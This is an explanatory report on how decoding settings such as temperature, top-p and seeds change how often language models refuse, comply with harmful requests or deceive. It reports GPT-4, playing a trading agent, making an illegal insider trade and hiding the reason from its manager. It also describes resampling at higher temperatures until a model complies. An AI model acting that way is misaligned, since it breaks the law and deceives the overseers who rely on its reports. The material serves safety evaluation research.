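# How temperature, top-p and random sampling affect whether a language model behaves harmfully or deceptively

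## How a model's probabilities become one answer

A large language model takes in a text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A token is a word or piece of a word. A separate, much simpler procedure, the decoder, picks one token, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the answer is complete. Most decoders pick partly at random, so the same model can write different answers to the same request. Real models do this even when the request is dangerous, refusing in one run and helping in the next.

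Whoever runs the model can usually adjust how the decoder picks tokens. The best known of these decoding settings is temperature, which makes the choice more or less random. Two others, top-p and top-k, exclude improbable tokens. All three change how often the model gives a harmful answer, so anyone who tests for harmful behaviour has to choose values for them. A test that asks each question once records only one of many possible answers. The harmful rate is more informative. It is the share of runs from one starting point, at stated settings, that end in harmful or deceptive output.

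Chat models refuse dangerous requests because of safety training. After its first round of training, a model will continue almost any text. Developers then train it further to make some answers more probable and others less so, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes as aligning models with human preferences using a trained reward model. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, which is working that comes before the answer. The decoder draws the trace token by token, just as it draws the answer. In Claude Fable 5.1 this step is always on, according to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*.

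In this report, an answer is deceptive if it states or implies something false, or hides something the other party has asked about, when the text in the model's context (its instructions, the facts it received, its own reasoning trace) shows the truth. If a model gives the wrong date for a battle because its training data had the wrong date, that is a mistake rather than deception. Experiments use a judge, either a second model or a fixed rule, to label each output. The label describes only the output and leaves open whether anything inside the model counts as an intention.

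### Scores, softmax and temperature

The model's raw output at each step is a list of numbers, the logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A logit can be positive or negative, and only the differences between logits matter. The softmax function turns the list into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. Temperature, T, comes in before that, as a number that divides every logit. Mistral's *Temperature*, a guide from the French AI company, gives the usual formula:

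p(token i) = exp(z_i / T) / [exp(z_1 / T) + … + exp(z_n / T)]

Here z_i is the logit of token i and n is the size of the vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula returns the model's original probabilities. Lowering T widens the gaps between logits, which makes the leading token more probable. Raising T narrows the gaps and flattens the distribution. T = 0 would divide by zero, so software generally treats it as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In Mistral's illustration, a small model has to name the best mythical creature in one word. At T = 0 it always answers "Dragon", but at T = 0.2 it has some chance of choosing the token "Un", possibly the start of "Unicorn".

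For example, a model that has just read a dangerous request might have only three possible continuations. It can refuse, hedge (give a vague answer with warnings) or comply, with logits of 4, 2 and 0 respectively. At T = 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 63.0, so the probability of compliance is 1 in 63, or 1.6%. At T = 0.5, the logits double to 8, 4 and 0, and the probability of compliance falls to 1 in 3,037. At T = 1.5, the logits shrink to 2.67, 1.33 and 0, and the probability of compliance rises to about 1 in 19.

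| Continuation | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4 | 98.2% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 88.1% | 100% |
| Hedge | 2 | 1.8% | 11.7% | 19.8% | 11.9% | 0 |
| Comply | 0 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0 | 0 |

In ten thousand runs, the same model with the same logits would give about 3 compliant answers at T = 0.5, 160 at T = 1 and 520 at T = 1.5.

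Refusal leads in every column because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that always preserves the top choice. Raising the temperature in this example can move the probability of compliance towards one third, but never above that of refusal. Softmax also never gives a continuation a probability of exactly zero while T is above zero. Safety training can make compliance very rare, but ruling it out at a given step requires greedy decoding or a cut-off.

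### Top-k, top-p and the random draw

Cut-offs are there to improve the quality of the text. A real vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, most of which would make no sense at any given point. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote incoherent text when the decoder drew from the full distribution, and they blamed this tail of improbable tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but the probabilities add up. If the tail holds 1% of the probability at each step, a passage of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one token from it, and the model then continues from text that already contains a mistake.

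Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, drops the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Because k is fixed, it can be too small when hundreds of next words would be reasonable, which makes the text bland. It can also be too large when only one or two would be reasonable, which lets in unsuitable tokens and, after rescaling, makes them more likely. Holtzman and colleagues instead proposed top-p, which they called nucleus sampling. The decoder adds up token probabilities from highest to lowest until the total reaches p. It then keeps only the tokens it has counted and divides each one's probability by that total.

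In the example, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 and T = 1 keeps refusal and hedging and removes compliance. Refusal alone has a probability of 0.867, which is below the threshold, and adding hedging raises the total to 0.984. Top-k with k = 2 would have the same effect, and k = 3 would remove nothing.

The settings also interact. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, but top-p may not. If the software applies temperature first, then at T = 1.5 refusal and hedging together reach only 94.8%, just under the 95% threshold, so top-p also keeps compliance, at 5.2%. As the temperature rises past about 1.47, the chance of compliance jumps from zero to about one in twenty. If the software instead applies top-p first, to the original probabilities, it removes compliance at every temperature. Readers can therefore learn little about which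 answers were possible from a reported "top-p 0.95" unless the report also gives the temperature and the order of operations.

The last step is to draw one option at random. A common method lays the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generates a random number to pick a point on it. At T = 1, refusal covers the line from 0 to 0.867, hedging from there to 0.984, and compliance the rest, so a draw of 0.99 produces compliance. At T = 0.5, the same draw produces hedging. A draw of 0.96 produces hedging at T = 1 and compliance at T = 1.5. Computers generate these numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a starting value, called the seed, so the same seed yields the same series of numbers. A sample request in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets temperature to 0, top-p to 0.95, top-k to 20 and the seed to 5, though under strictly greedy decoding the last three settings would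 have no effect.

Users of several leading commercial models can no longer change these settings. Google states that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore temperature, top-p and top-k, and that future models will return an error if a request includes them. LiteLLM, whose software passes requests on to many companies' models, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature or top-p other than the default. A user on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message according to which only a temperature of 1 is allowed. Outsiders can send such models the same request repeatedly, but only at the settings the company has fixed. Experiments that vary the temperature therefore have to use older models, models with downloadable weights, or the developers' own access.

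### The odds at a two-way branch

Call each continuation that can follow from the same partial text a branch, and take two of them, A with the higher logit and B with the lower. Write the gap for z_A − z_B. Dividing one softmax expression by the other cancels the long denominator, which leaves

p(B) / p(A) = exp(z_B / T) / exp(z_A / T) = exp(−gap / T)

This holds no matter how many other tokens there are. If A and B are the only options, B's probability is 1 / (1 + exp(gap / T)). For a gap of 2, that is 1.8% at T = 0.5, 11.9% at T = 1 and 20.9% at T = 1.5, while A's probability falls from 98.2% to 79.1% over the same range. As T rises further, B's probability approaches one half but never exceeds it.

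Lowering the temperature reduces harm only when the safe branch is already the more likely one, because the formula has no term for harm. If the harmful branch is B, the less likely one, a higher temperature makes harm more frequent. If the harmful branch is A, because the model usually lies in that situation, a higher temperature makes lying less frequent and a low temperature makes it almost certain.

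The two movements can cancel out over a whole set of requests. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, gave multiple-choice exams to nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had no statistically significant overall effect on accuracy. On two of the ten subject exams given to GPT-3.5, accuracy on individual questions did change significantly with temperature, largely because the model's repeated answers to each question at zero were all right or all wrong, but the average over the questions stayed about the same. The average rate of harmful responses over hundreds of requests could likewise stay flat while the rates for individual requests change.

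Rare branches are the most sensitive to temperature. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) includes a proof that dividing the logits by T is the same as raising the probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling, so the odds at any temperature are the odds at T = 1 raised to that power. Odds of one in a million at T = 1 become one in a trillion at T = 0.5, one in ten thousand at T = 1.5, and one in a thousand at T = 2.

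But temperature has a practical ceiling. Raising it also makes very unlikely tokens more probable, which takes probability from both refusing and helping, and eventually the text is too incoherent to do either. Renze and Guven saw GPT-3.5's accuracy fall quickly above T = 1 and reach zero around 1.6, where the text had become incoherent.

### From tokens to whole answers

A trajectory is one complete sampled run, including any reasoning trace and the final answer or action. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026, *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*). For example, a trajectory of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.35.

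Temperature adjusts each factor in this product separately, without accounting for later tokens. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) call it myopic for this reason in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*. The alternative is to raise the probability of every complete answer to the power 1/T and rescale once, over all possible answers. Karan and Du prove that the two methods are not equivalent, contrary to what they describe as a common misconception.

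Sharpening the distribution at each token and sharpening the distribution over complete answers can move the harmful rate in opposite directions. Suppose the first token opens a refusal with probability 0.6 and a compliant answer with probability 0.4. The refusal can continue in three wordings, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the compliant answer in two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The five complete answers then have probabilities of 0.24, 0.18 and 0.18 for the refusals and 0.36 and 0.04 for the compliant ones. At T = 1, the model complies in 40% of runs. Ordinary temperature sampling at T = 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities and rescales them, which cuts compliance to 31%. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the five complete answers instead raises compliance to 52%, because most of the probability of compliance is in a single wording, while the probability of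 refusal is split among three.

Per-token temperature divides the probabilities by a new total at every step. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that it matches whole-answer sharpening only if the product of those totals is the same for every answer, which it generally is not. In another two-token example, from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with a token whose continuations are uncertain get 0.308 of the probability under per-token temperature 1/2 and 0.213 under whole-answer sharpening. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) prove that the two distributions can be arbitrarily far apart even for sequences of two tokens. Exact whole-answer sharpening would require a sum over every possible text, which is infeasible, so "temperature" in practice means the per-token kind.

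A higher temperature is guaranteed to increase variety only in the choice of a single token. Mattei and Loureiro built a toy model whose first token is nearly a coin flip, 51 to 49. The slightly more likely token leads to another near coin flip, while the other leads to an almost certain continuation. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the more likely token more often, so more runs reach the second near coin flip. Over part of the temperature range, this makes the complete texts more varied. The effect in their example is small, and they leave open whether it matters in real language models.

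Greedy decoding has a similar weakness, because it can miss the most probable complete answer. In the tree above, it takes the refusing opening, at 0.6, and then the most common refusal, which gives an answer with a probability of 0.24. The most probable complete answer is the compliant one, at 0.36. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, gives another example, in which greedy search misses a four-token sequence with a probability of 0.054 and returns a less probable one. A refusal at temperature zero is therefore weak evidence about the model's most probable answer. Even knowing that answer would be weak evidence about typical behaviour, since this model refuses in 60% of runs at T = 1. Holtzman and colleagues note that finding the most probable answer in a real model is intractable. The usual approximation, beam search, carries several partial texts forward at once, and in their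 tests it tended to get stuck in repetitive loops.

### What the decoder leaves unchanged

For a given text, the decoder doesn't change the model's logits for the next token, which were 4, 2 and 0 in every column of the table. It can only reweight the continuations or remove some of them.

Training changes the logits. In the standard form of reinforcement learning that Talwar and colleagues describe, ideal training would give each complete answer a new probability proportional to its old one times exp(reward / β), where β sets the penalty for straying from the original model. If refusing a dangerous request earns a reward 5β higher than complying, the odds of compliance fall by a factor of e^5, about 148. This training favors answers based on their content, to the extent that the reward tracks it, whereas the effect of temperature depends only on the size of the logits. Because exp(reward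 / β) is never zero, even ideal training leaves some chance of compliance wherever the original model had one, and real training only approximates the ideal.

Each token the decoder picks can strongly affect what follows, because it becomes part of the text the model reads. Once "Sure" has been drawn, the next logits are computed from text that includes it, and they may strongly favour continuing helpfully. Such turning points seem to be few. Zhou and colleagues observe that a reasoning trace typically contains a handful of real choices, such as whether to prove a theorem by induction or by contradiction, and that most of the remaining tokens carry out the choice. They looked for these choices where uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises, then tested those places by resampling, which means keeping a trace up to a chosen point and generating the rest again many times. For each problem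 in a mathematics benchmark, they took the five points with the largest rises and the five with the smallest, and generated 16 new endings from each point. The sudden rises were a useful guide to the real choices, whereas cuts at random positions tended to change only local detail. Similarly, a harmful answer hundreds of tokens long can result from one improbable token near the start, with hardly any improbable tokens after it.

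## The same harmful requests at several temperatures and seeds

One can measure how much chance determines a real model's answer by sending it the same dangerous request many times, changing only the temperature and the seed, and counting how often the verdict changes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) did this with four chat models. The study first appeared in December 2025, and Larsen revised it in October 2026.

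Larsen tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and Google's Gemma 3 12B. These are small models, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts), and by late 2026 they are also old. The 876 requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections of harmful requests, and Larsen used them without adding any of the tricks people use to get around refusals. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses. Top-p and top-k were off, so at temperature 1 the decoder sampled from the model's unaltered probabilities.

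A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every response as a refusal, a hedged answer (limited help with warnings) or full compliance. Any change of label between runs of the same request counts as a flip, including a change from a refusal to a hedged answer.

### The stability index

For each request, Larsen takes the most common of the three labels and divides its count by the number of runs:

stability index = (runs with the most common label) / (all runs)

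In 20 runs, one request for harmful instructions produced 3 refusals, 9 hedged answers and 8 compliant ones. Its index, the share of runs with the most common label, is 9/20, or 0.45. The index would be 1 if all 20 runs had received the same label, and the lowest possible value with three labels is 7/20. The study classes a request as unstable if its index is below 0.8, which means that fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agree.

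The index measures agreement between runs, not safety, so a model that complied 20 times out of 20 would score a perfect 1. A request with 16 refusals and 4 compliant answers scores 0.8 and counts as stable, even though a fifth of the runs were harmful. If the model instead refused 15 times and gave 5 hedged answers, the request would score 0.75 and count as unstable, even though the model never fully complied. The index therefore needs to be reported with the compliance rate, which was 40% (8/20) for the request described earlier.

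### Flips by model, temperature and topic

Across all 20 runs, 18% to 28% of the requests flipped, depending on the model, with an average of 24.9%. The table shows the share of requests that flipped across the five seeds at each temperature, then across all 20 runs. The last column shows the share of all responses that were refusals.

| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | All 20 runs | Refusals |
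|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 78.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 81.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 92.5% |

Averaged over the models, the flip rate rose from 7.8% at T = 0 to 19.4% at T = 1. The largest increase came between T = 0 and T = 0.3, and Qwen 3 hardly changed above 0.3. The trend is far too regular to be due to chance, but it is small across all requests because most never flip at any temperature.

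A flip rate also depends on how many times the tester asks. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time and otherwise complies. The tester has a 23% chance of seeing a flip in five runs and a 64% chance in 20. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable, and the 24.9% would grow with a hundred seeds.

Instability varied widely by topic. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found that those for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, with an average index of 0.57 and 89% of them unstable. Requests about hacking (22% unstable) and misinformation (20%) were much more stable, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Requests containing obvious danger words such as "bomb" also tended to be slightly more stable. This pattern makes sense if safety training gives clear examples for some topics and leaves others vague. Inconsistent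 refusals are also less worrying for copyrighted text than for weapons.

The topic figures are only a rough guide, because the study does not state which model and judge they come from, and they don't fit its totals. Unless the keyword groups overlap, the shares for copyright, hacking and misinformation imply 132 unstable requests, about 15% of the set, but the highest overall share of unstable requests in the study is 14.3%.

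### How far to trust a single test

A request's index is also the chance that one run, picked at random, gets the request's most common label. For the request with an index of 0.45, a tester who asks once will get that label less than half the time. The average index over all requests is how often a test that asks each request once would match the most common label.

When Llama 3.1 70B judged Llama 3.1 8B's responses, a single run matched the majority of all 20 runs on 92.5% of requests. When each run was compared only with the majority of the five seeds at its own temperature, agreement fell from 98.7% at T = 0 to 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1. Using three runs instead of one at T = 1 raised agreement to 94.8%. Larsen therefore recommends taking more samples at higher temperatures.

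These numbers are somewhat too high because the run being tested also counts toward the majority. The majority is also a poor standard when harm is rare. If a model refuses a request 17 times and complies 3 times, a single test that records a refusal counts as correct, even though the model gives a harmful answer 15% of the time. When the harmful rate is 1%, a tester needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

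*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that a model that refuses a harmful request once may still comply on another try. Its author tried 50 harmful goals 100 times each, with no special attack prompt and at an ordinary temperature, and about 42% of the goals drew at least one harmful answer. The author read and judged the answers alone and calls the figure an informal observation, so it suggests a large effect, but the exact number is uncertain.

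A model's average over many requests varies less between runs than its result on any single request, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested six models on 100 attack prompts, and the share of safe answers varied between five seeds with a standard deviation of up to 4.8 points. Some of that variation may come from the attack, which is also partly random. If the runs are independent, sampling alone can give a standard deviation of at most 5 points with 100 requests and 1.7 points with 876. A 3-point difference between two models on a single run of a small test may therefore be due to chance.

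### What weakens the headline figure

The 24.9% figure includes moves from refusing to hedging. When Larsen treated hedged answers as safe, the average fell to 11.4%, and when they counted as harmful it was 17.8%. These three numbers imply that the model moved only between refusing and hedging in 13.5% of cases, and only between hedging and complying in 7.1%. That leaves about 4.3% in which the same request drew both an outright refusal and full compliance, which is what most people would understand by a flipped safety decision.

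The judge also adds noise. Under greedy decoding the five seeds should make no difference, yet Llama gave five identical responses to only 73.4% of the requests and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. When all five responses are identical, any difference in their labels must come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave mixed labels to identical text for 1 of 643 Llama requests and 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 requests, so it caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at T = 0. It ran at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were also randomly sampled. There is no such check for Qwen 3 and Gemma 3.

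Two different judges disagree more often than one judge disagrees with itself. The judges Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B gave the same label to 89.1% of the responses from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Counting only those responses lowered the flip rate for the two tested models from 26.8% to 17.5%. Judge error could account for less than this drop, because judges often disagree on borderline responses, and a model that produces borderline responses is itself inconsistent.

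None of this easily explains why flips increased between T = 0 and T = 1 in all four models, since judge noise is present at every setting.

### More flips without more harm

Compliance did not rise with the flips. It was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, compared with an average of about 6% over all temperatures, calculated from the study's other counts. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to be helpful. That is possible, because with top-p off the decoder can sample even very improbable tokens. But flips can increase without changing the harmful rate even when every answer is coherent.

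Suppose that, at a low temperature, a model always complies with two of ten harmful requests and always refuses the other eight. A higher temperature makes both behaviours less certain, so the model might comply with each of the first two 80% of the time and with each of the other eight 5% of the time.

| | Low temperature | Higher temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate over all runs | 20% | 20% |
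| Requests that flip within five runs | 0 | 32% |
| Requests with at least one harmful answer in five runs | 20% | 38% |

The higher temperature doesn't put the average user in more danger, but it greatly helps someone who keeps asking until the model complies. Requests that had almost no chance at the lower temperature now occasionally succeed.

Real models can behave much like this. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 malicious requests to two Llama 2 chat models under 49 combinations of decoding settings, with 49 answers per request and combination. The harmful rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual requests spread out as the temperature rose. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while more of them went from practically no chance of success to a small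 one. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer among the 49 therefore rose. An automatic classifier judged the answers, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, but the pattern follows from the arithmetic of softmax and there is no obvious reason why it should be peculiar to that model.

Larsen also estimated how many attempts a persistent user would need. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, about 13%, at least one of the 20 runs ended in full compliance. The median expected number of attempts before the first compliant answer was 2, counting only these 454 combinations. In the other 87%, the judge labelled none of the 20 answers compliant.

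More recent models show the same widening. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, collected the requests that each of seven models refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each request at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. They measured the share of these requests for which at least one of the ten answers was coherent and not a refusal. Between T = 1 and T = 2, this share rose from 14.2% to 28.4% for Qwen3.8-27B, from 16.9% to 38.2% for Gemma 4 E4B, and from 3.2% to 15.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the lowest share of the seven at T = 1.

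These shares overstate the growth in harm. Some of the requests were harmless and the model had refused them needlessly, so answering them is an improvement. The selection also included only requests that the model refused under greedy decoding, so the count includes changes from refusal to compliance at a higher temperature but misses changes from compliance to refusal. In the ten-request example, this method would look only at the eight requests that start at zero and would report a rise.

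With Llama 3.1's standard top-p of 0.9, the study's detector flagged 70.5% of the model's answers as garbled at T = 1.5 and nearly all of them at T = 2, so the study used a stricter cut-off for that model to keep the text readable. Few people would choose to run a chatbot at such high temperatures, so the figures for T = 1 are closer to ordinary use.

### Llama and Mistral models after fine-tuning

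Raising the temperature can increase average harm in one family of models and have no effect in another. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on ordinary question-and-answer data. Such fine-tuning is known to weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. The researchers repeated the training five times with different seeds and tested each resulting model on 440 unsafe instructions at temperatures of 0 and 0.7.

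For every Llama configuration, the average harmful rate was higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0. Temperature had no visible effect on the Mistral models. The Llama ranges for the two temperatures overlapped considerably, so a researcher who had trained only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion. The training seed had a large effect by comparison. In the most extreme case, harmful rates ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across Llama models that differed only in training seed.

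The Llama result is slightly puzzling given such high rates, because a higher temperature should make compliance less frequent when it is already the more likely outcome. Average compliance could still rise if the model's remaining refusals were much less stable than its compliant answers. That is plausible after training that weakens refusals, but the study did not test it. The study also sampled fairly cautiously, using a moderate temperature and dropping every token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one, which excluded very rare continuations.

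In the study, for example, the same fine-tuned Llama model was asked at T = 0.7 for the meanest possible remark about Asian students. In one run it said the user should be ashamed, and in another it called the students a threat to the nation.

### Reasoning models

The evidence that temperature makes models less safe on average is stronger for those that write a long reasoning trace before they answer. An early study of this is Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, from February 2025, which tested twelve reasoning models of that time, most of them from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It used two measures of safety, both based on K answers to each request, with K = 5:

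Safe@1 = (number of safe answers) / K

Safe@K = 1 if all K answers are safe, otherwise 0

If four of the five answers to a request are safe, the request scores 0.8 on Safe@1 and 0 on Safe@5. Averaged over many requests, Safe@1 is one minus the harmful rate, and Safe@5 is the share of requests whose five answers are all safe. DeepSeek's full R1 model scored 93.7% on Safe@1 and 78.3% on Safe@5 for 60 forbidden requests from the StrongReject benchmark. So about 6% of its answers were unsafe, but 13 of the 60 requests got at least one unsafe answer in five tries.

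When Jiang and colleagues varied the decoding settings for two small models, R1-7B and R1-8B, safety fell as the temperature rose, while top-p and top-k made little difference. The only figure in their text is for R1-7B, whose Safe@5 dropped from 30% to less than 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. Safe@5 falls whenever answers become more varied. In the ten-request example, it drops from 80% to 62% while Safe@1 stays at 80%. The samples were also small. The study's other sampled tests used 50 and 60 requests, so a ten-point drop in those tests would come from five or six requests.

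The greedy and sampled columns in the same study's main table can't be compared to find the effect of temperature, because they cover different sets of questions. The greedy results come from the full sets of 310 and 250 requests, and the sampled results come from the small sets. R1-14B, for instance, scored 42.8% safe under greedy decoding and 58.0% with sampling, but that difference can't be attributed to sampling alone.

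*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later sweep. It introduces PreSafe, a training method meant to make a model decide whether to refuse before it starts to reason. The researchers applied PreSafe to two small DeepSeek reasoning models, then varied temperature, top-p and top-k one at a time. Harm generally rose with each of them, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, a set of requests disguised to get past refusals, the harmful rate climbed steeply above a temperature of 0.8. On the plainer requests of StrongReject, the Llama-based model stayed safer than the Qwen-based one.

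The size of this effect is uncertain. The study counts any failure to refuse as a successful attack, so confused, useless answers at high temperatures could raise the harmful rate, whereas in Larsen's study incoherence may have lowered it. The sweep's judge, GPT-4o-mini, also flagged answers as harmful more readily than the other three judges that Chen and colleagues compared. About 23% of the answers it flagged were false alarms, measured against the four judges' combined verdicts. Still, false alarms would have to become much more common just above T = 0.8 to produce the whole climb, and the 2025 result is in the same direction.

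Across these studies, a higher temperature reliably makes verdicts on individual requests less stable. It raises the average rate of harmful responses in some models and leaves it unchanged in others. Increases appear to be more common in reasoning models and with disguised requests.

### How small chances add up in long reasoning

Part of the difference may be sheer length. A short refusal can be settled within a few tokens, while a reasoning trace can run to thousands, and each real choice along the way is a chance to take a harmful turn. Suppose a trace has n such points, and at each one the model takes the harmful turn with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that it does so at least once is

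1 − (1 − q)^n

With 20 points at 0.5% each, that is 9.5%. With 20 points at 2% each, it is 33%.

By the formula for a two-way branch, a moderate increase in temperature, from 1 to about 1.36, raises the probability of a turn from 0.5% to 2%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 reduces that probability from 0.5% to 0.05%.

| Temperature | Chance at each point | Over 20 points | Over 100 points |
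|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.05% | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1.36 | 2% | 33% | 87% |

The difference between the first two rows is easy to see over a whole trace, but a tester who looked at a single point would need hundreds of runs to detect it.

Real traces differ from this calculation, mainly because a model can correct itself. Jiang and colleagues judged the reasoning and the final answer of DeepSeek's R1 models separately. On StrongReject, 57.2% of responses contained unsafe reasoning, but about two in five of those still ended in a safe answer (22.4% of all responses). On WildJailbreak, fewer than one in five did. If wrong turns in the 20-point example ended safely as often, the harmful rate would fall from 9.5% to 5.8% at the StrongReject recovery rate, or to 7.8% at the WildJailbreak rate. Some responses had safe reasoning but an unsafe answer, 1.7% on StrongReject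 and 6.5% on WildJailbreak.

The points aren't independent either. One step towards helping can make further such steps far more likely, or it can prompt the model to stop and reconsider. Risk is also concentrated in certain requests, as the topic figures for copyright suggest. If 5% of requests have a 10% chance at every point and the rest have none, the average chance per point is still 0.5%. But the harmful rate over 20 points is 4.4%, less than half of what the simple formula gives.

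An experiment with shortened reasoning provides a rough test of the formula. Chen and colleagues limited the reasoning traces of three DeepSeek models to various lengths, from 1,024 tokens down to almost nothing. On StrongReject, the harmful rate fell fairly steadily as the limit came down, as expected if every stretch of reasoning adds some risk. On WildJailbreak, it stayed high from 1,024 tokens to 32 and dropped sharply only when hardly any reasoning was left. If twenty points were spread evenly over 1,024 tokens, fewer than one would fall in the first 32, and a harmful rate of 33% would drop to about 1%. So with disguised requests, the reasoning probably turns harmful very early, and the many tokens after that add little risk.

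## An AI trader offered inside information at eleven temperatures

In the experiments described so far, a person asked for something harmful and the model either helped or refused. An agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a job, can also do harm that nobody asked for. In the best-known test of this, a model manages a stock portfolio and receives an illegal tip. The outcome is whether the model places one order, so testers can run the scenario hundreds of times at each temperature and count the orders.

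### The trade and the lie

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, made the scenario public in November 2023, and Hogg (2023) reported it for Fortune in *An AI bot performed insider trading and deceived its users*. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*, by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, gives the full account. OpenAI's GPT-4 plays Alpha, a trading agent at WhiteStone, an invented firm that badly needs profits. A colleague, Sally, tells Alpha that a surprise merger will send one company's shares soaring, and adds that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered that inside information had been used. Alpha can buy the shares or leave them alone. If it buys, it later has to report the trade to its manager, Amy, and can admit or hide the reason. GPT-4 was willing both to make the trade and to hide the reason.

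Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that this result depends partly on the decoder. The experiment ran at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.95, and lies were counted only among runs in which the model had traded. If a model trades in 30% of runs and lies in 90% of those, 27% of all runs end in a lie, and the decoding settings can change both the trading rate and the lying rate.

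To find out how much of the lying comes from the model, Shkolnikov measured how strongly Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B preferred each answer before any sampling. The question was whether non-public information had reached Alpha before the announcement. The preference for hiding this was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the prompt described Amy as unaware of the tip than when she already knew. So the models' probabilities favour concealment more when it can mislead someone. The effect depended heavily on phrasing. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones.

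Sampling can also produce a false answer even when the model gives the true one a higher probability. In a separate test, the same two models answered yes-or-no questions about records in their context, such as an equipment log. The decoding settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false.

### Seven models from T = 0 to T = 1

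The Aithos Foundation, a research group in Amsterdam, ran Apollo's scenario at a range of temperatures. Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025), in *Low Temperature Evaluations*, reported the first results, for six models, and Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, describe a sweep of seven. The sweep covered eleven temperatures, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 300 runs per model at each temperature, or 23,100 runs in total. Top-p was 1, so the decoder excluded no tokens. The researchers counted insider trades but did not score the later report to the manager, so the sweep measures the rate of harmful behavior but not of deception.

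| Model | Runs that ended in an insider trade |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% at T = 0, rising to 53.3% at T = 0.6, then falling |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% at T = 0, rising to about 30% from T = 0.7 upwards |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 59% to 76% throughout, drifting down as T rises |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-OSS 120B | Indistinguishable from zero throughout |

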